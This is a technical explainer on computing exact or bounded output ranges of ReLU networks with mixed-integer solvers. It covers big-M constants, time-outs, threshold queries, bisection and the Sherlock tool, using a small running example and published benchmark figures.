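Using a symmetric constant loses most of the benefit of recomputing the ranges. After the first split, x₁ + x₂ ranges over [−1, 2], but a symmetric constant must be at least 2, so the range returns to [−2, 2]. The loss is larger for lopsided ranges. For a ReLU whose input lies in [−1, 10], separate constants allow an output of at most 0.91 when the input is 0, while a symmetric constant of 10 allows 5.

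This network has three unstable ReLUs, so the solver needs at most 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 nodes. With k unstable ReLUs, the limit is 2ᵏ⁺¹ − 1. In the example, a solver with M = 100 still gets the right maximum, but only after fixing every ReLU. If it had to stop after seven nodes, it could prove only that y ≤ 50½.

A constant that is too small is more dangerous than one that is too large. With M = 0.5, the constraints exclude every input where x₁ + x₂ or x₁ − x₂ lies outside [−0.5, 0.5]. The largest output on the remaining inputs is 0.5, and the solver would report it as the certified maximum with no sign of an error.

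Very large constants also cause numerical errors, because solvers accept a 0-or-1 variable that is only very close to 0 or 1. If b = 0.00001 counts as zero and M is 10,000, the constraint h ≤ M·b lets a ReLU that should be off output 0.1.

In 2017, Cheng and colleagues compared using M = 10,000 for every ReLU with using smaller constants from interval arithmetic, which carries the input limits through the network one layer at a time. They tested both on questions about whether a small disturbance could change a network's classification. The smaller constants gave mixed results, cutting the time for one question from 478 seconds to 187 but raising it for another from 517 seconds to 764.

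They gained more from a slower step, which was to solve a small MILP for each ReLU, covering only the preceding layers, to obtain better constants. Combined with their splitting order, this answered five of the seven questions that had exceeded the one-hour limit with both simpler choices of constant, four of them in about two minutes or less. But it slowed down easy questions, in one case from 0.3 seconds to 18.7 seconds.

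### How much time goes into preparation

Tjeng et al. (2019) measured these effects on classifiers of handwritten digits. They tested whether any small change to an image could alter the predicted digit. This is a yes-or-no question rather than a full maximisation, but it uses the same encoding. They ran Gurobi 7.5.2, a commercial solver, on eight processors with a time limit of 1,200 seconds.

To get l and u, they first applied interval arithmetic to each ReLU. If that didn't settle the sign of the ReLU's input, they solved linear programs for tighter limits. On a convolutional network with 4,804 ReLUs, each image took 3.52 seconds on average, with 3.44 seconds spent preparing the constants and 0.08 on the search. For more than 95% of the images, the search ended without splitting on any ReLU.

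They then replaced each pair of limits with one symmetric big-M constant, the larger of −l and u. The mean time rose from 3.52 seconds to 4,598 seconds, and 3% of the images timed out. Most of the extra time went into preparation, which took 4,465 seconds of the new total. The search took 133 seconds, and the average number of nodes rose from 1.91 to 1,279. Loose limits in one layer loosen the limits in later layers, so many more ReLUs probably needed the slow linear programs.

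Two other changes had smaller effects. Going straight to linear programs, without trying interval arithmetic first, raised the mean time to 7.77 seconds. Computing the limits over all possible images, instead of just the small neighbourhood in question, raised it to 58 seconds, not counting an hour of initial preparation.

### Unstable ReLUs and other predictors

The total number of ReLUs is a poor predictor of running time. Tjeng and colleagues compared two networks that each had 4,804 ReLUs but were trained differently. The network with about 121 unstable ReLUs per image took 3.52 seconds on average, while the one with about 546 took 135.74 seconds.

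| Network and training | ReLUs | Unstable ReLUs | Digits ruled out in advance | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| small convolutional, trained with proved bounds | 4,804 | 121 | 6.6 | 3.52 s |
| small convolutional, trained on adversarial examples | 4,804 | 546 | 3.1 | 135.74 s |
| large convolutional, trained with proved bounds | 48,064 | 312 | 6.9 | 46.33 s |
| two hidden layers, trained on adversarial examples | 400 | 55 | 4.8 | 3.69 s |
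| one hidden layer, trained with proved bounds | 500 | 298 | 0 | 312.43 s |

The number of unstable ReLUs is a better guide to solving time, but it isn't enough either. The 500-ReLU network had fewer unstable ReLUs than the 48,064-ReLU network and took almost seven times as long. One difference is that the preliminary bounds for the small network hadn't ruled out any digit as the highest-scoring one, so the solver had to compare the correct digit with all the others. On a different image collection, a network with 107,496 ReLUs, about 1,906 of them unstable, took only 15 seconds on average and timed out on 0.31% of the images.

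The amount of work also varies widely between images, which the averages don't show. For the slower of the two networks with 4,804 ReLUs, the solver explored no nodes on the median image, but more than 20,000 on the hardest 1% of images, with a maximum of 50,360. A user who tests a few inputs may conclude that a network is easy to analyse, then find an input that takes the whole time limit.

Later verifiers still use branch and bound but bound each case differently. *Dynamic Algorithm Termination for Branch-and-Bound-based Neural Network Verification* (Kaulen, König and Hoos, 2025) describes the leading tools as branch-and-bound methods, and two of the three tools tested in the paper process cases in batches on graphics processors. These tools mostly compute quick approximate bounds for each case instead of solving a full linear program.

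### Depth and training

In a 2025 study, Plate and colleagues trained 1,080 networks to imitate three standard test functions with two inputs. They then used Gurobi 11.0.1 to minimise each network's output, which gives the lower end of its range, with a limit of 300 seconds. The networks had between one and ten hidden layers of 25 or 50 ReLUs.

Constants from interval arithmetic typically grew exponentially with depth. For example, suppose every ReLU in a layer outputs between 0 and c, and a ReLU in the next layer takes 25 of these outputs, about half of them weighted 0.2 and the rest −0.2. Its input can be as high as about 2.5c if all the positively weighted ReLUs are at their maximum and the others are at zero. If every layer multiplies the bound by 2.5, the constants grow by a factor of about 9,500 over ten layers. The real outputs may grow far less, because the ReLUs all depend on the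 same two inputs.

Plate and colleagues tightened the constants by solving two linear programs for each ReLU, one for each end of its input range. This roughly halved the width of the ranges. It also cut the running time by 43% on the problems that the solver finished both with and without tightening. But the number of problems finished within 300 seconds barely changed, from 911 to 912 out of 1,080, because a search that would take hours still exceeds the limit when its running time is halved.

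A tighter relaxation of each ReLU has a similar limitation. Plate and colleagues describe one by Anderson and others that is as tight as possible for a ReLU given the limits on the previous layer. It adds many variables, and its inventors found no significant speed-up. In the running example, it would still give a first bound of 2, because at the centre of the box it allows each of the first two ReLUs to output 1. Only a constraint linking the two could rule that out.

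A constant weakens the relaxation when it is large compared with the values the ReLU actually takes, so its absolute size matters less. Multiplying a ReLU's incoming weights and constant by a positive number, and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number, leaves the network's function unchanged. Plate and colleagues used this to shrink the constants to about 39% of their former size, but the running time fell by only 6%. In the example, scaling the first ReLU up by a factor of 10 raises its constant from 2 to 20, but the first bound on y stays at 2 because the outgoing weight drops to 0.1.

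Changing how the networks were trained made a much bigger difference. Plate and colleagues added a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights, which pushes many weights towards zero. Without the penalty, the solver finished 151 of 360 problems, and none with 50 ReLUs per layer and more than four layers. With a moderate penalty, it finished 352, and the problems it could solve either way took about a ninth of the time. The penalised networks had more stable ReLUs and fewer linear regions. Strong penalties made the networks less accurate, especially on the most irregular of the three functions.

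Networks trained with dropout, which randomly switches off units during training to prevent overfitting, had three to four times as many linear regions and took about five times as long to minimise.

A network can sometimes be simplified after training. Tjeng and colleagues set 80% of the first-layer weights and 25% of the second-layer weights to zero in their 500-ReLU network. The solver's mean time fell from 312 to 70 seconds, and the share of images that timed out fell from 16% to 3%. The error rate on test images rose only from 4.18% to 4.22%. However, the simplified network is a different network, so its output range gives no guaranteed bounds on the original's.

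### Predicting a time-out

Runs that time out can take up most of the computing time. In one set of 500 questions that Kaulen and colleagues tested, a leading verifier answered 193 within the 600-second limit. The other 307 runs took about 51 of the 51.7 hours for the whole set.

Kaulen and colleagues tried to recognise such runs early. Every ten seconds, a statistical model estimated whether the run would finish in the time left. It used the number of unstable ReLUs and the bounds from before the search, along with signs of progress such as the current bounds, the depth of the tree and the share of cases closed. The method stopped a run only if the model predicted a timeout with at least 99% confidence.

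On average, the model identified 84% of the time-outs and wrongly stopped 5% of the runs that would have finished after the first ten seconds. Total running time fell by 64%. The model had to learn from earlier runs of the same verifier on the same kind of problem, and it did poorly where there were few examples. It identified only 9% of the time-outs for one combination of verifier and benchmark, and for another it wrongly flagged as time-outs 53% of the solvable runs that lasted past the first check. A user with a single new network and no earlier runs on similar problems has no such model.

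### What an interrupted run proves

A solver that hits its time limit still returns two useful numbers, the incumbent and the proven bound. If it stops after the third node in the example, the incumbent is 1 and the proven bound is 4/3, so the maximum lies between 1 and 4/3. If it had tried only the centre of the box, the incumbent would be 0, and the resulting range of 0 to 4/3 would be less informative but still correct.

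Two of the 2017 papers appear to disagree about whether a solver must reach the optimum to give a valid bound. Cheng and colleagues wrote that it must, for the small MILPs they used to find limits for individual ReLUs. Tjeng and colleagues replied that the solver can stop at any time and still give a valid bound.

The two claims are compatible if they refer to different numbers. The incumbent, which is the best solution found so far, is not a safe upper limit until the search is complete, because an untried input may give a higher output. The proven bound is safe from the start, since every open case has a relaxed maximum no higher than that bound. Cheng and colleagues' warning is right about the incumbent but wrong as a general statement about interrupted runs, so Tjeng and colleagues are right to correct it.

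The distinction matters most when the result becomes a constant in a larger program. An incumbent from an interrupted run may be too small, in which case the larger program excludes real inputs without warning, as with M = 0.5 in the example, and can report a false maximum. A proven bound that is too large only slows the later search.

Two interrupted runs, one maximising and one minimising, give both an outer and an inner bound on the output range. If each run in the example stops after its first node, the proven bounds give the outer bound [−1, 2], and the incumbents may already give the inner bound [0, 1]. Neither run has to finish if the two intervals differ by at most the tolerance δ at each end.

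Time-outs on yes-or-no questions leave similar uncertainty. Tjeng and colleagues found that a small change could make the 500-ReLU network misclassify 14.36% of the images, and the solver timed out on another 16.45%. The true share of images open to such a change is therefore between 14.36% and 30.81%.

### Limits and stopping values in current solvers

In Gurobi 13.0, the attribute `ObjVal` holds the value of the current solution. `ObjBound` holds the proven bound, which is an upper bound when maximising and a lower bound when minimising (Gurobi manual, *Attribute Types*). The log prints both values and the gap between them during the search, so a user can see which of the two has stopped moving.

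A user can limit the running time with `TimeLimit` or the number of nodes with `NodeLimit`. According to Gurobi's *Parameter Groups*, the solver may stop well after the limit, because it checks only at certain points. When a limit stops the solver, it reports a status other than "optimal".

A gap limit ends the search once the incumbent and the proven bound are close enough. Gurobi's relative gap limit is `MIPGap`. FICO's *MIPRELSTOP* describes the rule for a competing solver, which stops when the difference between the two values is at most a chosen fraction of the larger of their absolute values. The default is 0.0001. With a setting of 0.05, the solver accepts a solution within 5% of the optimum.

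When the aim is an output range, a limit on the relative gap can stop the search too early or too late. After three nodes in the example, the incumbent is 1 and the proven bound is 4/3, so the relative gap by FICO's formula is 25%. Adding 10 to the network's output shifts the range without changing its width, but the values become 11 and 11⅓ and the gap drops to 2.9%, so a 5% limit would now end the search. For the minimum, the incumbent is 0, so the relative gap is 100% for any proven bound below zero, even −0.001. Computing the range to within a tolerance δ therefore requires a limit on the absolute difference between the incumbent and the bound.

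Gurobi also has two settings that can end a run early when the user needs only a yes or a no, as in a threshold query. `BestObjStop` ends the run when the incumbent reaches a chosen value, and `BestBdStop` ends it when the proven bound does. If a controller's command must stay below 1.5, a run on the example network can stop at the third node, where the proven bound reaches 4/3. Gurobi's *Parameter Reference* advises adding a small tolerance to either value, because rounding can keep the run going after it has met the target. Both settings return the same status code, so the user has to check the incumbent and the proven bound to see which setting ended the run.

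Not every solver has settings to stop a MILP search both at a target objective value and at a proven bound. HiGHS, an open-source solver, has `objective_target` for the first, but its *List of options* describes `objective_bound` as a stopping rule for the dual simplex method, which solves linear programs. A HiGHS user who wants to stop a MILP search at a certain proven bound may therefore have to monitor the bound while the solver runs.

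## Why finding the maximum costs more than testing a threshold

A solver can often answer a threshold query long before it could certify the maximum. If the output can reach the threshold t, the solver can stop as soon as it finds an input that does so. If it can't, the solver can stop once its upper bound falls below t, and a rough bound is enough when t is far above the true maximum. Certifying the maximum means ruling out every higher value, however close, so it is at least as hard as refuting a threshold just above the true maximum.

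### The argument step by step

Call the true maximum p, and suppose the solver uses the same relaxations and the same splits for both tasks.

1. If t is at most p, the answer is yes, and the solver can stop at the first input whose output is at least t.
2. If t is above p, the answer is no. The solver has to split every case whose relaxed maximum is at least t, and it can discard all other cases.
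3. To certify p, the solver has to split every case whose relaxed maximum is above p. A better incumbent cannot spare it any of these splits, because no real output is higher than p.
4. When t is above p, a relaxed maximum of at least t is also above p. Certifying the maximum therefore takes every split that refuting t takes, and often more.

*Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2020) shows that an algorithm for finding the maximum needs only a small change to test a threshold instead. The solver starts with the threshold as its incumbent, before it has found any input. It then prunes every case that cannot beat the threshold and stops at the first input that does.

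Allowing a tolerance δ brings the two tasks closer in difficulty. The solver can stop once the gap between its upper and lower bounds on the maximum falls to δ, which takes roughly as much work as proving that the output never reaches a threshold δ above the maximum.

Solvers choose their splits by rules that may depend on the objective, so the argument may not hold for every run. The argument is consistent with the earlier result that testing a threshold and finding the maximum are equally hard in the worst case, because the worst case includes thresholds just above the maximum. A user's fixed safety limit may be much further above the maximum.

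### Testing the argument on the example

The table below applies the argument to the running example, whose maximum is 1, using the search tree that splits on x₁ first.

| Question | Answer | Margin | Nodes | What settles it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can y reach 3? | no | 2 | 1 | the first relaxed maximum is 2 |
| Can y reach 1.5? | no | 0.5 | 3 | both halves have a relaxed maximum of 4/3 |
| Can y reach 1.01? | no | 0.01 | 7 | all four remaining cases have a relaxed maximum of 1 |
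| Can y reach 0.5? | yes | 0.5 | 1 | the input (0, 1) gives 1 |
| What is the maximum? | 1 | none | 7 | the input (0, 1) and the same four cases |

Finding the maximum takes seven nodes, the same number as refuting 1.01. Refuting 1.000001 would take seven too, because the last four relaxed maxima are exactly 1. With a tolerance of 0.5, the solver could stop after three nodes, when the gap is 1/3.

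The order of the splits can change how many nodes a query takes. If the solver splits on x₁ + x₂ first, both halves have a relaxed maximum of exactly 1.5. This bound doesn't rule out an output of 1.5, so the query about 1.5 now takes seven nodes, while a query about 1.51 still takes three.

Small margins also make "yes" answers harder to find. The solver confirmed 0.5 immediately because the first relaxation happened to return a corner where y is 1. Otherwise, it would have had to search for an input where y is at least t. For t between 0 and 1, these inputs fill a fraction (1 − t)²/2 of the box's area. For t = 0.5 that is 12.5%, so random guessing would take 8 attempts on average. For t = 0.99 it is only 0.005%, and guessing would take 20,000.

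The margin matters only relative to how loose the relaxation is. Multiplying both the output weights and the threshold by 1,000 multiplies the margin by 1,000 but leaves the search unchanged. The 3-SAT network built from all eight clauses on three variables shows that even a query with a fairly large margin can need a longer search. The network's maximum is 7, so testing whether the output can reach 8 has a margin of 1, twice that of the 1.5 query above. But the first relaxation allows 8, and so do both halves after a split on one variable's ReLU. Splitting on a second variable lowers the bound to 7½, so the query takes seven nodes instead of three. Testing a threshold above 7 and up to 7½ also needs a split on the third variable, for a total of 15 nodes, and so does finding the maximum.

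### Measurements of the margin's effect

In 2020, Bunel and colleagues varied the margin while keeping everything else fixed. Their networks classified handwritten digits as odd or even from a short list of principal components, numbers that summarise the main ways in which the images differ. The base network had ten inputs and four layers of 25 hidden units. The experimenters tested whether any input could make the "odd" score exceed the "even" score by more than a chosen threshold. They could set both the answer and the margin by changing this threshold.

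Bunel and colleagues tried margins from 1 to 10,000 in both directions, with a limit of two hours per run. Questions with large margins were easy whether the answer was yes or no, but those with small margins were significantly harder. Almost all the tools followed this trend, which suggests that the difficulty comes from the question rather than from a weakness in one algorithm. Gurobi, using the mixed-integer encoding, was less consistent, and they suspect that it switches strategy with the size of the problem. They advise caution about generalising from the collection, which has only 27 networks.

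Questions with small margins can still be quick to answer. Another of their test sets contains 500 questions about a network that predicts whether two vehicles will collide. The questions come from a binary search for the largest region in which the prediction stays the same, so some thresholds are extremely close to the point where the answer changes. Most tools still answered all 500 within about ten seconds. The network has only two hidden layers, of 40 and 19 units, so even a thorough search can finish quickly.

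### An objective can help if the solver may stop early

A user with a yes-or-no question can leave out the objective and ask the solver for any input that meets the threshold, but this feasibility form is not necessarily the better choice. Bunel and colleagues compared it with a version in which Gurobi searched for the most extreme output, but a callback (a small function that runs during the search) stopped it as soon as it found a violation of the property.

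The version with the objective did no worse on the ACAS Xu networks. On the collision network, it gave the correct result for all 500 queries, while the feasibility form, with the same encoding and bounds, returned some false counterexamples. The feasibility form stops at the first solution that just meets the threshold, and because of the large big-M constants, some of those solutions were not real outputs of the network.

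This can happen in the running example. Suppose M is 100 and the solver accepts b = 0.00001 as zero, so that a ReLU that should be off can output 0.001. When testing whether y can reach 0.5, the solver may return the input (0, 0.4995). Its constraints allow 0.4995 from the first ReLU and 0.001 from the second, for a total of 0.5005, but the real output is 0.4995. If the solver were maximising y, it would continue towards (0, 1), where the real output is 1 and an error of 0.001 does not affect whether y reaches 0.5.

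This protection is limited because the same constraints allow y = 1.001 at (0, 1), so a solver testing a threshold of 1.0005 could wrongly return yes with or without an objective. Running the real network on the proposed input would expose the error. Bunel and colleagues also report conflicting results for a second version with an objective, which left the encoding to Gurobi. It has a perfect score on the collision network in an appendix, but according to the main text it returned several incorrect counterexamples.

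Leaving out the objective doesn't guarantee a fast answer. In the 2020 survey by Liu and colleagues, a mixed-integer method without an objective failed to settle one ACAS Xu question within 24 hours. A related method that looked for the smallest input change that breaks the property also failed. Both were teaching implementations, written for readability rather than speed.

The extra computation needed to find a maximum comes from proving that no higher output exists. An objective can still guide the search towards extreme outputs when testing a threshold, as long as the solver may stop once it has determined whether any output exceeds that threshold.

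Some methods gain little from stopping early. *Global Optimization of Objective Functions Represented by ReLU Networks* (Strong, Wu and colleagues, 2020) discusses methods that compute the exact set of possible outputs as a collection of polyhedra. Finding the maximum takes one linear program per polyhedron, while checking that all outputs satisfy a list of linear limits takes one per polyhedron for each limit. With five limits, the check could need five times as many linear programs as the maximum. Strong and colleagues find that search methods keep largely the same structure when an objective replaces the threshold, except that a counterexample no longer ends the run, and they used this to turn a verifier called Marabou into an optimiser.

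### Adding objectives to logical solvers

Threshold queries also suit satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers, which decide whether a formula that mixes arithmetic with "and", "or" and "not" has a solution. Each ReLU becomes an "or": either its input is at least zero and its output equals its input, or its input is at most zero and its output is zero. One part of the solver chooses between these alternatives, and another checks the resulting linear constraints with the simplex method. According to *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), this approach does not scale to large networks, partly because the number of simplex runs can grow exponentially with the number of ReLUs.

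In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz and colleagues proved that threshold queries are NP-complete and introduced an algorithm that postpones these choices. The algorithm keeps a trial value for every variable and lets some values temporarily violate their ReLU constraints. It repairs the violations one at a time, and splits a ReLU into two cases only if it has repaired that ReLU too often.

Reluplex has no objective, and its relaxation is looser than the one in the example's search tree because it limits an unstable ReLU's output only by the ReLU's largest possible value. In the example, this allows 2 from each of the first two ReLUs, so the first upper bound is 4 instead of 2, which is too high to settle even the question about 3 without further work. In the 2020 tests by Bunel and colleagues, Reluplex answered 79% of 188 ACAS Xu questions within two hours. Their best method, which split the input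 box and computed tighter bounds, answered 98% within one hour. Part of the difference may come from the software, because Reluplex used a different and possibly slower linear-program solver.

Optimisation modulo theories adds an objective to SMT. *Optimization Modulo Theories with Linear Rational Costs* (2014) presented two general procedures for minimising a linear cost, when SMT research had paid little attention to optimisation. In tests that did not involve neural networks, its tool was competitive with the closest existing optimisers and often beat them. *Generalized Optimization Modulo Theories* (2024) extends the framework to cases where some solutions cannot be ranked against each other, so that one definition covers the existing single- and multi-objective problems. It lists linear and binary search among the established strategies.

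Linear search finds the maximum through a series of threshold queries. In the example, the solver might first find y = 0 at the centre of the box. It then requires y > 0 and finds an input with output 0.5, then requires y > 0.5 and finds (0, 1), where y = 1. Finally, it requires y > 1 and has to prove that no such input exists. This last query always has a margin of zero, so the solver cannot avoid the slowest proof.

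Many of these tools calculate with exact fractions, which can represent a strict requirement such as y > 1 without rounding. But the fractions can grow longer with each multiplication, which slows every step. Strong and colleagues, citing Katz and colleagues, say that exact arithmetic reportedly scales poorly compared with the less precise arithmetic of ordinary optimisers. They did not test such tools themselves, so this is weak evidence about how current tools would perform on output ranges. Intel has applied one such tool, described in *SMLP* (Brauße, Khasidashvili and Korovin, 2024), to hardware design. It uses SMT solvers to optimise neural networks and other learned models.

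Calculating with exact fractions can prevent wrong answers, but only if the problem's numbers are not rounded before they reach the solver. *From MiniZinc to Optimization Modulo Theories, and Back (Extended Version)* (2019) compared an exact solver, OptiMathSAT, with three solvers that round their intermediate results. The three returned many incorrect answers on problems with fractional values, while OptiMathSAT was correct on all but one group of problems, which came from machine learning. A translation program had rounded the fractions in that group before OptiMathSAT received them, affecting at least 237 problems.

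Other solvers include the tolerance in their answer. *Robustness of Neural Networks to Parameter Quantization* (2019) uses dReal, which either proves that a formula has no solution or reports that it has one if the constraints may shift by a chosen amount δ. With δ = 0.02, dReal may report that y can reach 1.01 within δ because y reaches 0.99. If the gap between y's maximum and the threshold is smaller than δ, dReal may therefore fail to determine whether y reaches the threshold.

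### Limits on what "exact" means

An exact maximum is normally calculated for an idealised network with unlimited precision. Rounding in the solver or in the network itself can make this value differ from the maximum of the network as it actually runs.

Most optimisation solvers use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of digits, and accept solutions that satisfy the constraints only approximately. A method that is complete in theory can therefore give wrong answers. Bunel and colleagues built networks that subtract one copy of a subnetwork from an identical copy and then add a positive constant, so the output is the same positive number for every input. Reluplex still reported counterexamples to the claim that the output is positive. Liu and colleagues found numerical problems in two of the methods they tested.

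Even a perfect solver would leave the second source of error. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) proves that a correct bound on the idealised network may fail for the network that actually runs. Floating-point addition depends on the order of the operations, and parallel hardware may change that order from one run to the next. The result also depends on the precision. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 1 in 64-bit arithmetic but 0 in 32-bit arithmetic, where 2²⁴ + 1 has too many digits to store.

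Their example can make a certified range wrong. Suppose a designer adds the expression 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ − 1 to the output y of the running example. The expression equals zero, so the exact output range is still [0, 1]. But if a 32-bit program evaluates the expression from left to right and then adds y, the expression contributes −1 and the range becomes [−1, 0]. Szász and colleagues used the same idea to build networks that change their behaviour in a chosen computing environment, and every verifier they tested failed to detect this. Verifying with more precise arithmetic doesn't help, because the result still describes the idealised network rather than the program that runs.

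Without such sabotage, the differences may be much smaller. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with the activation function x/(|x| + 1), which never decreases in exact arithmetic. In 32-bit arithmetic, raising the input from 15 to about 15.000003 lowers the result from 0.9375 to about 0.93749994. A range calculation that assumes the largest input gives the largest output would pick the wrong end of this interval. Errors can build up over many operations, and the paper cites earlier work in which errors were large enough to invalidate many safety proofs.

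A margin can absorb rounding errors if their size has a known limit. Suppose the running program's output never differs from the exact output by more than 0.001. To show that the program's output stays below 1.01, it is enough to show that the exact output stays below 1.009, which still takes seven nodes. But the exact output reaches 1 and rounding might add another 0.001, so no analysis of the exact network can show that the program's output stays below 1.0005, even if it computes the maximum to more decimal places.

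A reliable limit on the error is hard to find because the error depends on the number format and the order of operations, which a description of the network usually leaves out. Szász and colleagues suggest that fixed-point arithmetic, which keeps a set number of digits after the point, might give a guaranteed limit.

Another option is to verify the program code itself, including how it rounds numbers. Manino and colleagues tested eight general software verifiers on 912 examples, ranging from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave the correct answer for 11% of the examples and a wrong one for 3%, and they could not reliably check more than one layer at a time.

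## Closing in on the range with repeated yes-or-no queries

A verifier that only checks whether the output can exceed a given threshold can still find an output range, because each answer narrows the interval that contains the maximum. Even a fine tolerance takes few queries. Most of the computing time goes to thresholds close to the maximum and to starting each query from scratch.

### Bisection

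Bisection keeps a bracket [L, U], an interval known to contain the maximum. L is an output that some input reaches, and U is a proved upper bound. The search repeatedly halves the bracket:

1. Ask whether the output can reach the midpoint t = (L + U)/2.
2. If the answer is yes, raise L to t, or to the witness's output if that is higher.
3. If the answer is no, lower U to t.
4. Stop once U − L is at most the tolerance δ.

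This takes at most log₂((U − L)/δ) queries, rounded up. In the running example, the output at the centre of the box is 0, and the first relaxation proves that y never exceeds 2, so the bracket starts at [0, 2]. With δ = 0.01, the ratio is 200 and its base-2 logarithm is about 7.6, so eight queries are enough. The node counts below assume that the solver splits on x₁ first and starts every query from scratch.

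| Threshold | Answer | Margin | Bracket afterwards | Nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0 | [1, 2] | 1 |
| 1.5 | no | 0.5 | [1, 1.5] | 3 |
| 1.25 | no | 0.25 | [1, 1.25] | 7 |
| 1.125 | no | 0.125 | [1, 1.125] | 7 |
| 1.0625 | no | 0.0625 | [1, 1.0625] | 7 |
| 1.0313 | no | 0.0313 | [1, 1.0313] | 7 |
| 1.0156 | no | 0.0156 | [1, 1.0156] | 7 |
| 1.0078 | no | 0.0078 | [1, 1.0078] | 7 |

The eight queries take 46 nodes in total, while a single maximisation finds the exact answer in seven nodes. The last six thresholds all lie between 1 and 4/3, so each of those queries needs the whole tree. For the lower end of the range, the bracket starts at [−1, 0] and the search needs seven queries of three nodes each, while a single minimisation takes three nodes.

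A coarser tolerance saves only a few queries, but those are the slow ones. With δ = 0.1, the search for the maximum stops after five queries and 25 nodes. A wide starting bracket adds few queries, only two when the search starts from the crude bound [−2, 4].

The starting bracket must be correct. If a user guesses that U is 0.8, the solver will return yes to every query, and the bracket will shrink towards 0.8 unless a witness exceeds it and exposes the mistake. Strong and colleagues' bisection tool first queries the verifier for a valid upper bound, then starts halving the bracket. They also point out that bisection may never end if it has no tolerance and uses exact arithmetic. In the example, L would stay at 1 while U came ever closer without reaching it.

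With several processors, a user can test several thresholds at once. Testing seven evenly spaced thresholds cuts the bracket to an eighth of its width, so three rounds replace the eight sequential queries. But this takes up to 21 queries in total, and each round lasts as long as its slowest query.

A bisection should therefore be judged by the total time its queries take. *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (2025) reports its results this way, for a binary search over the confidence a classifier must have before its predictions count as robust. The paper also marks whether any valid input reaches the confidence value that the search returned, and in some settings none does. Similarly, the upper end of a bracket may be a value the network never outputs. In the example, 1.0078 is a safe upper limit, but the network never reaches it.

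### Queries that time out

A time-out leaves the query unanswered, so it should not move either end of the bracket. Suppose the solver, limited to three nodes per query, answers the first two queries in the table but runs out of nodes on the third, at 1.25. The user should then report [1, 1.5], because some input reaches 1 and none reaches 1.5. Counting the time-out as a no would give [1, 1.25], which happens to be correct here but is unproven.

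The search can still try other thresholds inside the open bracket. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) uses a rule for this when searching for the largest input change that leaves a classifier's answer unchanged. After a time-out at the midpoint, the search tries the point a quarter of the way from one end, then a quarter from the other, then moves on to eighths. In the example, this rule would test 1.125, which also times out, and then 1.375. The solver refutes 1.375 with three nodes, because both halves of the box have a relaxed maximum of 4/3. The bracket shrinks to [1, 1.375], and further attempts would bring U close to 4/3, the best upper bound that three nodes can prove.

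A solver with an objective narrows the range sooner. If it reaches its node limit while maximising y, it still returns its proven upper bound, here 4/3, which can replace U immediately, whereas a verifier that only tests feasibility may report nothing but a timeout.

A user who needs only a safe upper limit can count each time-out as a yes. L may then rise above any value the network can output, so it is no longer a valid lower limit, but U stays valid because only a refutation can lower it. Elsaleh and colleagues do something similar when searching for a small set of input features that is enough to fix a prediction. They treat a time-out as a counterexample, so the set may be larger than necessary but never lacks a feature it needs.

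Queries are most likely to time out near the point where the answer changes, because the margins there are small. Bosman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification*, saw this when searching over the size of the input change. They ran 798 queries on three digit classifiers with a one-hour limit on each, and 474 timed out, many of them close to the size at which the network stops being robust. The share is high partly because they deliberately added queries around that point. Their solver also had no quick way to look for counterexamples, and most of the queries that probably had a counterexample timed out.

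### Sherlock's combination of climbing and testing

Sherlock, the range-finding tool by Dutta and colleagues, needs fewer queries because it first climbs to a high output and then tests whether anything higher exists. To find the upper end of a range, it works as follows:

1. Choose an input and find the linear region that contains it.
2. Solve a linear program to find the highest output in that region. Move to that point and continue in a neighbouring region until the gains become too small.
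3. Call the value reached v, and ask a MILP solver whether any input has an output of at least v + δ.
4. If so, resume climbing from the witness. If not, return v + δ as the upper end.

The local search uses the gradient, the direction in which the output rises fastest. The gradient is constant within one linear region, so the search can find the region's best point by solving a single linear program instead of taking many small steps. This point usually lies on the region's boundary, so in a 2018 version of the tool, Dutta and colleagues add a small random shift to start the next step in a different region.

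Suppose Sherlock starts the example at (0.5, 0.75), where y = 0.25. Throughout this region y = x₂ − x₁, so the linear program moves straight to (0, 1), where y = 1. With δ = 0.01, Sherlock then checks whether y can reach 1.01. The solver proves in seven nodes that it can't, so the upper end is 1.01. Sherlock used one query instead of the eight needed for bisection.

Starting at (0.5, 0) is less favourable because the output is 0 throughout that region, so the gradient gives no direction. Sherlock stays at 0 and uses the solver to check whether y can reach 0.01. The solver might return (0.5, 0.6), where y = 0.1. The local search then climbs from there to (0, 1), and the procedure ends after a second query, which again checks whether y can reach 1.01.

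The result is at least the true maximum and at most δ above it, because v is an actual output of the network and no output reaches v + δ. This guarantee holds even if the local search is poor, though the method then needs more queries.

The number of queries is also limited, because each successful one raises the best value by at least δ. If the first input gives u₀ and the true maximum is u*, at most (u* − u₀)/δ queries can succeed before the final refutation. If the search in the example starts at 0, this limit is 100, far more than bisection needs. Sherlock would come close to it only if every witness barely passed its threshold and the local search hardly improved any of them.

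Sherlock has to refute only one threshold, but that threshold is within δ of the maximum. Bisection also has to refute a threshold that close, and it usually spends time on several others first.

### What Sherlock could solve in 2017 and 2018

In 2017, Dutta and colleagues ran Sherlock with a tolerance of 0.001 on a controller with three inputs and two hidden layers of 300 and 200 ReLUs. They had trained the network to imitate a slower control method that steers a simulated system back to its resting state. For all states whose coordinates lie between −0.5 and 0.5, Sherlock bounded the command to [−2.688, 3.003]. An engineer could compare these numbers with the limits of the motor or valve that receives the command.

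Sherlock also handled an image classifier with 784 inputs and hidden layers of 200, 100 and 50 ReLUs. In one test, a block of 50 pixels in one corner of an image of a 5 could vary. The score for "5" stayed between 9.62 and 13.4, while no other score exceeded 5.71. Computing each score's range separately is enough to prove robustness here because the range for "5" lies entirely above the others.

Random networks were much harder. For each size, Dutta and colleagues generated 100 networks with non-zero weights drawn uniformly from [−1, 1], and limited each run to 20 minutes. They compared Sherlock with the verifier Reluplex, which they combined with bisection to find the range. They gave Reluplex a looser tolerance of 0.01.

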